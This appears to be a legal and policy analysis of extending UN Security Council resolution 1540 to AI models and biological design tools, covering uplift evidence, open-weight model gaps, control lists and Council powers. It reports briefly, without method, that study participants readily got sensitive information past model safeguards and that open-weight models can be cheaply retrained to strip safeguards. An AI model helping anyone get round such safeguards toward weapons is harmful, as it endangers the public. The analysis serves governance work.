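Sceptics think that information was never the main obstacle. A group that wants a weapon also needs materials, equipment, a place to work and people with practical skill, and a chatbot supplies none of these. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, finds that hands-on skill remains a significant barrier for non-experts. About 94 per cent of the participants in Hong and colleagues' study failed, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or hide from the police.

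The argument is even stronger for nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that nuclear monitoring has succeeded in the past because fissile material is hard to get and the plants that make it are easy to see. They are writing about governments, and a private group would find it even harder to get the material or hide a plant.

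Few non-state groups are known to have attempted mass killing with these weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, killed people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that governments should concentrate on materials and equipment, which paragraph 3 already requires them to control.

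The main objection to the reassuring laboratory result is that it is out of date. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against treating their findings as a worst case for newer ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work in which current models accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They also already have some of the skills that the novices lacked.

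Allison and Herzog make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Final assembly can take place in a small laboratory, and they expect language models to replace some of the expertise it requires. A group would still need fissile material, which better advice does not produce. They also simulate a race between technologies that help proliferators and technologies that help inspectors. The starting values are illustrative (50 for detection, 20 for evasion), so the simulation shows how quickly inspectors could lose their lead under certain assumptions but does not predict that they will.

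It is unclear why so few groups have attempted to acquire such weapons. If the difficulty of the work deterred them, AI could lead to more attempts, but it would change little if they did not want the weapons. On present evidence, biology deserves the most attention from drafters, and a trained person who lacks one or two skills is a greater concern than a complete beginner.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

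Any control on AI models has to allow for how quickly open-weight models, which can be freely downloaded, catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In 2024 it had estimated 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

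Both current figures describe general ability, and the gap between closed and open-weight models may be smaller in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a score of about 52 per cent for frontier models on a virology test. In Reflection's tests, Beam scored the same on a text-only version, and the best open-weight model reached 56.4 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions may differ, but it shows no sign of a large lead for closed models.

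Controls on copying would have limited effect if they covered only closed models, because a group could wait a few months and download an open-weight model that is about as capable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can cheaply retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and that licence terms against misuse are hard to enforce. Many open-weight models need little retraining anyway. On a test of high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse, ten of the thirteen models in Reflection's comparison scored 35.9 per cent or lower.

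### Where a rule could make a difference

A rule on model weights would have to apply before the weights are published. It could require developers to test a model before releasing it, or to protect unpublished weights from theft. It would also have to apply in every country with a capable open-weight developer, including China and the United States, because weights released in one country can be downloaded in any other. A rule for closed models alone would delay access by only three or four months, the time open-weight models currently take to catch up.

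*Specialised software* is a narrower target and would fit more easily into the existing control lists. Biological design tools are most likely to benefit people who can already do the laboratory work, which makes the concern plausible. But the trials do not show how much such tools would help them, and controls would also burden the many biologists who use these tools for medicine. The case for controls is strongest for unpublished tools closely connected to weapons. Listing tools that are already public would come too late to stop copying.

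Cloud providers can more easily spot a customer training a large model than one running it. Reflection used about 10,500 processors for four weeks in a single stage of Beam's training, and a provider would be very likely to notice a customer of that size. A small group does not need to train a model, because it can download a finished one. Running Beam takes much less computing power. At four bits per parameter, its 501 billion parameters occupy about 250 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but manageable on a rented server. To the provider, the customer renting that server would look like thousands of others. Controls on large training runs could therefore help governments learn about powerful models before release, but would rarely catch a would-be attacker.

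Developers have the most control over *access to a service*, though their safeguards do not always work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from mid-2025 models. But safeguards can be improved. After the radiological result, Amazon retrained its model and updated its content filter, and Gupta and colleagues report that the new version no longer exceeded their thresholds. Duties on service providers could make such testing and repair routine, at least for help that no open-weight model can yet match.

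## Extending coverage without a new Council resolution

Governments can control software and AI models without a Security Council vote, most quickly by adding them to their own national control lists. A supplier arrangement can agree on an entry for all its members, and because resolution 1540 defines related materials by reference to such lists, that entry may also widen other states' duties. The 1540 Committee can explain existing duties but cannot create new ones. Treaty bodies and the General Assembly are slower, but they include the states that the supplier arrangements leave out.

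| Route | Who decides | Whom it binds | What it can reach | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national list | One government | People and companies under its law | Any item it chooses | Weeks or months |
| Parallel national lists | Several governments, each for itself | People and companies in each country | Items they agree on informally | Months |
| A supplier arrangement's list | All members, by consensus | Members politically; the effect on others is disputed | Items within the arrangement's subject | A year or more |
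| A Committee matrix or guide | The fifteen Council members, by consensus | Nobody | How states report and carry out existing duties | Nearly three years for the first guide |
| Treaty and General Assembly processes | Treaty parties, or all UN members | Usually nobody, unless parties amend the treaty | Shared interpretations and definitions | Several years |

### Whether a new list entry widens the resolution

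The Council did not attach a list of controlled items to resolution 1540. *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, explains that the text does not specify which items states should control. By contrast, a list for the Council's sanctions on North Korea runs to 48 pages and distinguishes four kinds of electric detonator (UN Security Council, 2017). Exporters can look up what such a list forbids, but a Council committee has to agree on its contents. According to a footnote in that document, the list sets no precedent for other Council bodies, so the 1540 Committee could not easily cite it as a reason to write its own.

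Resolution 1540 refers to control lists that others maintain, but it does not say whether it means the lists as they stood in April 2004 or as they stand today. The wording favours the current lists. Paragraph 3(d) obliges states to "establish, develop, review and maintain" export controls, and reviewing them would achieve little if the controlled items could never change. The Council also asked states without control lists to draw them up, so it must have expected to rely on lists that did not yet exist.

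A government outside the arrangements can object that it never agreed to let some forty others rewrite its obligations every year. The objection is serious, but it applies more to what a state must do about a newly listed item than to whether the definition covers that item. If the Australia Group listed a biological design tool, the tool would probably become a related material everywhere. But paragraph 3 requires only "appropriate" controls, so a government outside the group would still have considerable freedom to decide how strictly to control it.

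Governments can also disagree about which arrangements are "relevant". The word might mean relevant to the weapons, or relevant to a state because it has joined. The second meaning would free Pakistan, which belongs to none of the four main arrangements, from all their lists. But the resolution also uses "relevant" for treaties, and one of its purposes was to reach states that had not joined them, which counts against the second meaning. The negotiating history provides some support for Pakistan's case. A yearbook appendix by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, quotes President Bush's 2003 request for "strict export controls consistent with international standards". The Council instead required "appropriate effective" controls, which suggests that it did not want to make the arrangements' lists compulsory.

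The Wassenaar Arrangement is a harder case than the other three because it covers conventional arms and general dual-use goods. Its list is best judged entry by entry, since the footnote separately requires that an item could be used for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or its means of delivery. An entry for advanced AI chips, for example, would count only if somebody could show that the chips could be used this way.

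The footnote's other category is items "included on national control lists", but the footnote does not specify whose lists. The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) repeated the phrase without clarifying it. Under a literal reading, an entry on Malaysia's list would bind Brazil, and any of 193 governments could legislate for the rest. The Security Council is unlikely to have intended this when its own right to legislate was in dispute.

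The European Union's practice also counts against the literal reading. Under its current dual-use regulation (published on EUR-Lex), one member state's national list can affect exports from another only if the second state's authorities have told the exporter that the item may be intended for a use of concern. If 27 closely integrated countries needed an express rule for this limited effect, an ambiguous plural in a UN footnote is unlikely to have given national lists a stronger effect worldwide.

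A national list most likely affects only the duty of the state that wrote it. This makes the duty partly circular, because unless a treaty or arrangement also covers a program, the state can widen its duty by listing the program and narrow it again by deleting the entry.

A more ambitious argument relies on the word "covered". SIPRI's *Intangible transfers of technology and software* (2024) describes a catch-all clause that the Missile Technology Control Regime added to its guidelines in 2003 for unlisted items, including software sent electronically. A lawyer could argue that the arrangement already "covered" such items when the Council adopted the resolution in 2004. An AI model supplied to a missile programme would then count as a related material without being added to a control list. But the clause only allows members to impose controls, and this argument would require every state to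 impose them.

### National lists

A government can control a program without settling any of these questions. In May 2025 Spain changed three of its national annexes, two of which list exports that are not on the EU's common list. Its official gazette, the BOE (2025), cites the need to respond quickly to current security challenges as one reason. In July 2025 Malaysia introduced controls on the export, transit and transhipment of high-performance AI chips, and in August it did the same for items usable in nuclear weapons or missiles, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a bulletin on export controls. Malaysia is not a member of any of the four arrangements, so a state can act without belonging to one.

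A national list is weak because it applies only in the country that adopts it. If Spain listed a design tool, a developer in a country without the same entry could still publish it, and Spanish users could download it. Some countries have no export-control law to attach a list to. UNODA reports that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had passed one by March 2026, although the group was preparing a leaders' declaration on the subject. Officials at a forum in Manila that month warned that lists and licensing procedures were no longer an adequate measure of a control system. They wanted governments to also consider how early authorities notice a risk and how well companies check their own sales.

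### Consensus in the supplier arrangements

A shared list closes some of these gaps. At Wassenaar, which has 42 member states, a government proposes an entry, technical experts negotiate the wording, and an annual plenary meeting adopts it if no member objects. Each member then writes the entry into its own law. The other main arrangements also decide by consensus.

Countries can be slow to put agreed controls into effect, particularly for software. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control certain tools connected with "intrusion software", which breaks into computers. When the United States proposed a rule to apply this in 2015, security researchers protested that it would also restrict the tools they used to find and report flaws. The members narrowed the entry in 2017, and the United States put it into effect in 2022. Biological design tools could cause a similar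 dispute, since medical researchers would need the same programs that worry governments.

Russia is a member of Wassenaar, and its disputes with Western members have held up many proposals since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several governments responded by adding similar entries to their national lists without waiting for a consensus. The United States issued its version on 6 September 2024, and it took effect the same day. It covers quantum computers and chip-making equipment, among other things, and the Federal Register (2024) describes it as the product of extensive discussions with international partners. The rule created new worldwide licence requirements, with an exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a commercial reason to adopt similar controls.

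The same method would work for software or model weights, and no single government could block it, but it would have less effect on resolution 1540. An informal group with no fixed membership or common list is hard to describe as a "multilateral arrangement", so the new entries would probably count only as national ones, each binding only the state that adopted it. Like-minded governments can move quickly because they leave out the states that disagree, but those include important ones such as China, which produces the most capable open-weight models and would have no duty to adopt the new entries.

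Controls on biological design tools may be easier to agree on than experience in the Wassenaar Arrangement suggests, because their natural forum is the Australia Group, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. A proposal to list a design tool could still fail if a member objected on behalf of its researchers or drug companies, but it would not depend on agreement between Russia and the United States. Adding missile software to the Missile Technology Control Regime's list would require that agreement, because Russia is a member.

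### The objection that these are closed clubs

States outside the arrangements object to having their duties defined by groups in which they have no vote. Pakistan raised this objection in 2004 and is in a strong position to repeat it. It sits on the Council until the end of 2026, and therefore also on the 1540 Committee, where one member can block a decision. The objection is also about trade, because members may refuse to sell a country the items on a list it had no say over.

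Supporters of the arrangements reply that the lists are public and that any state may copy all or part of them. The *Best Practice Guide on UN Security Council Resolution (UNSCR) 1540 Export Controls* from the OSCE, Europe's main regional security organisation, states that each country decides on its own system and that no single model exists. The members are also not all rich Western countries. Argentina is chairing the Nuclear Suppliers Group for the fifth time. According to UNODA, its deputy ambassador defended the arrangements at an event in New York in May 2026 as a way of defining transparent and fair trade controls.

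This reply is a good answer to the charge that the lists are compulsory, but it does not give outsiders a vote. Meeting a standard is not enough to join, because existing members admit new ones by consensus. China applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004 and is still outside it. Pakistan's objection would also be stronger if governments used list entries to extend resolution 1540 to AI, especially if they insisted that a new entry bound every state. Supporters will probably have more success offering an entry as a model that states may adopt.

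### What the 1540 Committee can change

All fifteen Council members sit on the 1540 Committee, so its advice does not come from a group of exporters in the same way. The Committee could start by adding a field to its matrices of national laws to record, for example, whether a state controls remote access to listed software or protects unpublished model weights from theft. This has some precedent, since the matrices have long had fields for intangible transfers and catch-all controls, although resolution 1540 mentions neither.

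A field in the Committee's matrices prompts officials to check their law and shows other governments where gaps remain, though it does not create an obligation. New fields would lower the Committee's worldwide implementation rate until states reported measures to fill them, and some governments might resist for that reason alone. The timing is also poor, since the experts have already begun updating the matrices for the 2027 review.

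The Committee can also issue guidance. In November 2022 the Council encouraged it to produce "voluntary technical reference guides" that states "could take into consideration". The experts began a pilot in 2024, based on a concept note the Committee had agreed. The Committee adopted the first guide on 8 September 2025, almost three years after the Council's request, according to the 1540 Committee's *What's New?* (2025) page. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) explains that the guide concerns export controls under paragraph 3(d). The Committee began promoting the guide in 2026.

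Export guidance can help licensing offices with many of the problems that software raises, such as when a download counts as an export, or whether a foreign customer who runs a program remotely needs a licence. Theft of model weights from a developer's computers falls instead under paragraph 3(a) and (b). *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of the journal 1540 Compass on those two sub-paragraphs, describes them as covering other sensitive items as well as nuclear, chemical and biological materials. A guide on securing listed software and technology would therefore fit the existing text.

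Such guidance could gradually gain some legal weight, because it would be part of the later practice that the International Court of Justice takes into account. If the Committee repeatedly advised states to treat listed software as "technology", a government would find it harder to argue that the footnote excludes software. Guidance could not bring an unlisted general language model into the definition, because it is voluntary and the listing requirement would still apply.

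The Committee's record suggests that guidance on AI would take a long time. About fifteen months after the Council adopted resolution 2663, Switzerland complained that the Committee still could not choose a subject for a separate task under paragraph 12 because one permanent member objected. The Committee later decided to give states examples of legislation from different regions and legal systems, and these could include laws that deal well with software.

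The 1540 Committee has also struggled to agree on its annual programme of work. In 2025 six drafts failed. The 2026 programme passed after a single draft with minor changes, and Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who worked on it, told UNODA that its drafters had succeeded partly by "deliberately avoiding areas that could have led to disagreement". A new field or guide on AI models could easily be such an area. Vacancies in the Group of Experts and UN staff cuts, which delay translations, make the Committee's work harder still.

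UNODA can do some practical work without the Committee's consensus. In September 2025, it and the University of Warwick launched 1540 TechHorizon, a project on the risks and opportunities that new technology creates for the resolution, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #2* (2025). Participants at its June 2026 symposium discussed AI, intangible transfers and harmful capabilities sold as online services. UNODA has also proposed an AI tool to help officials recognise controlled items, and is seeking partners and funding for it. These projects may help small licensing offices apply existing law, but they cannot determine what the resolution covers.

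### Treaty bodies and the General Assembly

The Biological Weapons Convention could be used to extend coverage without relying on control lists. It bans biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and its parties have repeatedly agreed that the ban covers new scientific developments. They could similarly agree that the convention's rules on transfer and assistance apply to help from software. Because resolution 1540 also refers to items covered by treaties, such an understanding would support a wider reading of related materials, and it would come from many more states than belong to the Australia Group.

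In December 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, including on scientific developments, national implementation and verification. They asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before their next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027. The parties are discussing a body to review new science, which could regularly examine biological design tools. But they work by consensus and have disagreed about verification for decades, and that dispute could block even a modest step on AI. The convention also does not cover nuclear or chemical weapons.

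The General Assembly includes all 193 UN members, which addresses Pakistan's objection to closed groups, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military uses of AI. They could examine how developers test models for dangerous biological knowledge, though some governments would argue that weapons should be discussed in other forums.

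Two other processes deal with security more directly. The UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all member states, began work in 2024 on recommendations about emerging technologies, in a three-year cycle ending in 2026, UNODA reports. The Assembly's working group on information technology ended in July 2025 after eleven sessions. Its final report lists malicious software among existing and potential threats and calls for AI systems and their training data to be safe and secure, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The report relies on voluntary norms of state behaviour. A drafter could borrow its language on AI security, which has the advantage that states outside the supplier arrangements helped to write it. Requiring anything of a developer would still take a national law or a binding Council decision.

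## Amending or supplementing the resolution by a Council vote

The Security Council amends a resolution by adopting another through its usual procedure. The new resolution needs at least nine votes in favour from the fifteen members and no vote against from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). A permanent member can abstain without blocking the text. Any Council member can propose a draft at any time, so governments that want resolution 1540 to cover AI models do not have to wait for a recommendation from the 1540 Committee.

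A new resolution can rewrite an old one, add duties to it or create an exception. On 9 December 2022, for example, the Council adopted resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions regimes. The Council thereby changed the effect of many earlier resolutions without renegotiating them. If a draft fails, the earlier law stays in force. Resolution 1540's duties on states have no expiry date, so a failed attempt to extend them to AI would not directly endanger them.

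### Binding wording and the 2027 review

Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's "decisions", so a paragraph's verb largely determines whether it binds them. In *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study of the negotiations, Datan (2005) finds legally binding duties for states only in paragraphs 1 to 3, where the Council used the formula "all States shall". The reference to Chapter VII applies to every numbered paragraph, but it does not make a request binding.

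The verb does not always determine whether a paragraph is binding. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice considered a resolution's wording, the debates behind it and the Charter articles it relied on, and treated a paragraph that began with "calls upon" as binding. But a government that dislikes a duty will read "calls upon" as a request, so the Council should write "decides that all States shall" if it wants to oblige states to control AI models.

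Paragraph 3 of resolution 2663, which renewed the Committee's mandate in 2022, lets the comprehensive review due before December 2027 recommend adjustments to that mandate. The review is therefore an official occasion to propose changes, though it is better suited to proposing that the Committee examine national controls on AI than to proposing that states be required to adopt them. The Committee could still report that the 2004 definitions leave out important software.

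Such a report would need consensus in the Committee, but no elected member can block a resolution alone in the Council. Supporters of an amendment could therefore win a Council vote even if the review did not recommend one. But they would lack a shared factual record, and a permanent member that objected in the Committee could veto the amendment in the Council.

### Four designs

The Council could extend the resolution in four main ways, and it could combine some of them in one text.

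| Design | Legal force | Reach | Difficulty | Risk to resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A changed definition of related materials | Binding, through the existing paragraph 3 | Every item the new words describe, in every state | High | High, because members could reopen the rest of the footnote |
| New binding paragraphs | Binding if the Council "decides" them | The specific duties the Council writes | High | Moderate, because governments may infer that the 2004 text never covered software |
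| A wider Committee mandate only | Binds the Committee and adds no duty for states | Reporting, guidance and help with national laws | Moderate | Low |
| A separate resolution on AI | Binding or voluntary, as the Council chooses | Potentially all military AI and much civilian AI | Very high | Low for the text, but the two resolutions could overlap and compete for staff |

Changing the definition of "related materials" would require the least new text. If the Council added certain AI models to it, all the controls in paragraph 3 would apply to them at once. But the Council wrote those controls for goods that a state can count and lock up. A government cannot account for every copy of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and requiring it to protect those copies physically would make little sense. The Council would have to limit the new definition to unpublished models or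 explain how each control applies to software.

The history of the present definition is also a reason for caution. According to Datan, the words "equipment and technology" entered the draft of paragraph 3 between 16 and 19 December 2003. This wording greatly widened what states had to control, and the negotiators responded by limiting the definitions to the purposes of the resolution. Datan thought people might still cite the definition of "means of delivery" as guidance elsewhere. A Council definition of a dangerous AI model would be even more likely to be used elsewhere, since governments have few agreed definitions to choose from.

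Reopening the footnote would also invite other changes. A government outside the supplier arrangements could offer its support in return for deleting the reference to the arrangements' lists, and that deletion would remove much of what paragraph 3 now covers. The sponsors could keep the existing text by withdrawing their draft, but after months of negotiation they might accept a bad bargain.

Adding new binding paragraphs would not change the footnote. The Council could, for example, require states to make developers protect certain unpublished model weights without also requiring border controls on them. The main legal risk is that a government might argue that the 2004 text contains no duty on software, because otherwise the Council would not have added one. A sentence reaffirming that paragraph 3 covers listed software in any form would answer this argument. The new text should also repeat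 paragraph 5's protection for the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, because Article 103 of the Charter gives Council decisions priority over other international obligations.

Widening the Committee's mandate would avoid most of these problems but achieve less. The Council could instruct the Committee to collect information on national controls over AI models and to help states that want to write such controls. This would be useful where officials lack expertise, but it would not affect a government that has decided not to regulate its developers. The Committee would also still need consensus to carry out the instruction.

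A separate resolution makes the most sense if the Council wants to deal with AI well beyond nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For a narrower purpose, it would mostly duplicate existing work. States would have to report to a new committee, or the 1540 Committee would have to monitor two resolutions with different terms.

### How the Council extended its counter-terrorism rules

The Council has extended a general resolution with new binding paragraphs before. Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, obliged all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and bring to justice those who plan or carry out attacks. It did not deal specifically with people who travel abroad to join a terrorist group. By 2014 thousands had gone to fight in Syria and Iraq, many of them for Islamic State.

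The Council responded with resolution 2178 in September 2014. Paragraph 6 recalls the duty in resolution 1373 to bring terrorists to justice and requires states to make it a serious crime to travel, or attempt to travel, abroad for terrorism. States must also criminalise paying for or organising such travel. The Council added these more specific duties without changing the wording of resolution 1373.

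Resolution 2178 also "calls upon" states to make airlines send passenger information to the authorities in advance. In December 2017 the Council made this request an obligation in resolution 2396. It also required states to develop the ability to use airlines' booking records and to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints, to identify terrorists. The Council adopted both resolutions unanimously under Chapter VII.

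The same approach could work for intangible transfers of technology, which the Council in 2016 only encouraged states to control. A new paragraph could make all or part of that request binding. Supporters could argue that states have had a decade to prepare and that many already control listed software.

The comparison is weaker for AI models. When the Council made advance passenger information compulsory, the International Civil Aviation Organization had already adopted a standard on it, and airlines knew what data to send. Governments have no equally settled standard for deciding which models could help make a weapon. Drafters should also avoid repeating a serious flaw in the counter-terrorism resolutions, which required new crimes without defining terrorism. Human-rights lawyers warned that governments could use these crimes against political opponents. A vague duty to control "dangerous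 AI" could similarly give a government an excuse to restrict encryption or independent research.

### Nicolini's two options

Nicolini, who argues that the present text excludes AI, proposes either updating resolution 1540 or adopting a new resolution on emerging technologies. In the update, the Council would add artificial intelligence, machine-learning algorithms, autonomous systems, AI-enabled weapons and "cyber-AI tools" to the resolution's definitions. States would have to pass laws on AI-enabled weapons and report on private AI development that affects national security. The Council would also widen the Committee's mandate to include digital technologies. This update combines the first three designs in the table.

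Nicolini likes this option because it relies on an existing global framework and on duties that states already understand. She also thinks it would avoid the political complications of drafting a new resolution. But she expects technologically advanced states to resist it, and she worries that the Council would stretch the resolution beyond its original purpose.

Nicolini's other, more ambitious option is a new resolution that would define AI-enabled weapons, regulate dual-use software and algorithms, and require states to control access to cloud services for training AI. It would also create international oversight of private AI companies and set rules on human control of weapons. She argues that the Council could design such a text for current threats without distorting resolution 1540, but warns that it would require consensus in the Council and could take years to negotiate.

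The two options differ less in procedure than Nicolini suggests. The Council can update resolution 1540 only by adopting a new resolution, so both options need the same nine votes and face the same veto. Neither legally requires consensus. An update would be easier only if it required less of states, and her version would require a great deal. It would introduce several undefined categories into a resolution whose three existing definitions were hard to negotiate.

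Her concern about stretching the resolution is more persuasive. States could probably recognise a duty to protect software for designing pathogens as part of the 2004 bargain, but a duty to report on private AI development in general would be much harder to connect with it. The Council could keep the advantages of the existing framework by choosing a narrower subject than she does.

### Weapons of mass destruction or AI-enabled weapons

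The Council would therefore have to decide whether to cover only AI that helps people obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to create a new category of AI-enabled weapons. Nicolini wants the new category because private groups can get AI-enabled weapons more easily than nuclear ones. A militia can buy commercial drones and download software for them, whereas a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and a large industrial effort.

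Her case study is a disputed 2020 incident in Libya involving the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, during a civil war between the UN-recognised government in Tripoli and the forces of Khalifa Haftar in the east. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, which circles over an area before diving at a target and exploding. Nicolini says that it used onboard sensors and machine-learning software to recognise images, and that people often cite the incident as the first known attack by an autonomous weapon.

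Even if the drone chose its own targets, the case does not clearly involve a non-state actor. Nicolini writes that Libyan militias reportedly used the drone, but also that Turkish drones were crucial to the recognised government. A militia fighting under that government's lawful authority would not be a non-state actor under resolution 1540, and her account does not establish that the group was acting on its own.

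A binding arms embargo, imposed by the Council in 2011, also already prohibited sending such weapons to Libya, and Nicolini reports that several states repeatedly violated it. The European Union's naval mission, launched in March 2020, had no mandate or capacity to watch the land and air routes that carried most of the weapons. The case is better evidence of weak enforcement than of a gap in the law, because a new category in resolution 1540 would have added another prohibition to one that governments were openly ignoring.

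The broader category would also affect ordinary armed forces. Many armies use or are developing systems that meet Nicolini's wide definition, and they would worry that new duties to control these systems might limit their own arsenals. Pakistan made a similar objection in 2004, saying that the Council was imposing obligations that could affect states' national security and right of self-defence (Talmon, *The Security Council as World Legislature*, 2005).

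Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, are already negotiating on autonomous weapons. Nicolini describes their 2025 sessions as constructive, despite disagreements over key terms. These talks can cover how soldiers use weapons as well as who may own them. Resolution 1540 is better suited to a narrower rule on help with weapons of mass destruction, which nearly all states agree private groups should not have.

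### Whether fifteen states may make law for all

Any binding version would revive an older dispute about the Council's powers. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) argues that until 2001 even the Council's more ambitious measures, such as administering territories and creating war-crimes tribunals, concerned particular conflicts. Resolution 1373 then imposed general duties on every state. Costa Rica told the General Assembly that the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time.

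Talmon illustrates the change by comparing two orders to freeze assets. Resolution 1390 (2002) applied to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida, the Taliban and people connected with them. Resolution 1373 used similar language but applied it to anybody who commits or attempts a terrorist act. Talmon reserves "legislation" for general and abstract duties like the one in resolution 1373, which cover an unlimited number of cases and usually have no time limit. On that definition, resolution 1540 is legislation, and a general rule on AI models would be too.

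When representatives of 37 states discussed resolution 1373 in a Council debate in January 2002, none complained that the Council was making law. Resolution 1540 was more controversial. India criticised the Council's growing tendency to "assume new and wider powers of legislation", and asked who would "monitor the monitors". Egypt denied that the Council had any legislative authority, and Indonesia said that global legislation by the Council was inconsistent with the Charter. Cuba, Mexico, Nepal and Namibia shared India's concerns.

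The objection is partly legal and partly democratic. The legal argument, as Musmeci (2023) describes it, is that the Council may use Chapter VII only in connection with specific situations. Matthew Happold, an international lawyer, made this argument against resolution 1373 in 2003, and Daniel Joyner applied similar reasoning to resolution 1540 in 2007. They see Chapter VII as a power to respond to crises and believe laws should be made through treaties, which each state can accept or reject. The democratic argument is that the Council's fifteen members, five of them permanent, can impose duties on 178 other states that have no vote.

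Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, argued in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002) that Council legislation could benefit the world if the members used it prudently, because treaty-making was too slow for urgent problems. Defenders can also cite the UN Charter, in which member states agreed that the Council acts on their behalf in maintaining peace. Article 41 lets the Council choose measures short of armed force and does not limit them to particular countries.

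Talmon accepts Council legislation under certain conditions. The Council must be dealing with a threat to international peace, because the Charter gives it these powers only for that purpose. The measure must also be necessary and proportionate, which limits general legislation to cases where a gap in the law is urgent and a treaty would take too long. The Council should also consider what the wider UN membership wants, since it depends on those states to carry out the rules. Talmon does not think Council legislation has replaced treaties as the normal way to make international law.

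His position fits what states have done better than Happold's does. Nearly all UN members have reported to the 1540 Committee, which would be strange if they considered the resolution invalid. The Council also adopted its general rules on terrorist travel in 2014 and 2017 with no votes against. In 2004, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst proposed this kind of acceptance as the test for Council legislation. But accepting a rule on nerve agents and centrifuges does not commit a government to accepting one on software that its universities use every day.

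Courts are unlikely to settle the dispute. The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Tadić* case that the Council is not above the law, but a trial chamber of the Rwanda tribunal held that courts could not review the Council's judgment of what threatens the peace. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that a Council decision must be treated as valid unless a court such as the International Court of Justice hears a case and is willing to rule otherwise. In practice, states can more simply refuse to comply if the Council stretches its powers beyond credibility, as *The Security Council as World Legislator*, a 2006 report from New York University's IILJ, points out.

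A rule on AI would start with less legitimacy than resolution 1373. The Council took several provisions of that resolution almost word for word from a 1999 treaty against terrorist financing, which the General Assembly had adopted but was not yet in force. As Datan notes, resolution 1540 had no such treaty behind it, although it demanded more of states. There is no comparable treaty on AI models either. Taking the rule's text from an agreement among many states, even a non-binding one, would partly make up for the lack of a treaty.

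An open debate before the vote would also help, but only if it could change the draft. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst found that the public debate of April 2004 led to very few amendments. The main negotiations had taken place in private, at first only between the United States and the United Kingdom. Governments asked to regulate their software companies would have good reason to expect a greater role.

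### AI as a threat to the peace

Article 39 of the Charter requires the Council to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it uses Chapter VII. The Council has already made much of the finding it would need to cover AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction. It called the proliferation of such weapons a threat to international peace and security in January 1992 and has repeated this several times. According to Talmon, it added means of delivery and illicit trafficking only in resolution 1540. The Council could extend the finding again to cover proliferation that relies on AI.

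A sceptic could reply that not everything that might contribute to a proliferation threat is itself a threat. Many technologies help weapon-makers, including electricity and the internet. The evidence on AI is also mixed. In 2004 the Council could point to A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, whereas the public case for AI controls still rests mostly on trials, forecasts and the models' rapid improvement.

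This uncertainty probably does not prevent a finding under Article 39, which covers *threats* as well as attacks that have already happened. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst describe resolution 1540 itself as responding to, or anticipating, a real threat that was less specific than usual. The Council could say that non-state actors might use certain AI systems to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and that this would worsen a threat it has already recognised. Present evidence supports that statement, at least for biology, and the Council need not declare that AI in general threatens peace.

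The Council would need to make a much broader finding to cover AI-enabled weapons as a whole. In October 2024 it met to discuss how scientific developments affect international peace and security, but discussing a subject is different from declaring it a threat. If some of these weapons make a particular conflict worse, the Council can respond with an embargo. It would be much harder to show that every drone with image-recognition software threatens the peace, including those that Council members own.

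The Council has faced political opposition over a weak finding before. In resolution 1422 (2002), it asked the International Criminal Court not to prosecute certain people serving in UN operations whose home countries had not joined the Court. Talmon reports that many states criticised the Council for failing to identify a threat to the peace. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously but renewed it in 2003 with only twelve votes. In 2004, the United States stopped seeking another renewal.

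### Whether a general rule on software would be proportionate

A threat to the peace does not justify every response. To meet Talmon's requirement of proportionality, a general rule on software must reduce the danger, achieve something that milder measures cannot, and avoid burdens disproportionate to its benefit.

A rule covering all capable AI models would come too late for models that people have already downloaded, and it would burden millions of harmless users. Governments could instead control many specialised programs through existing lists. A rule this broad would be hard to defend even to states that accept the Council's right to legislate.

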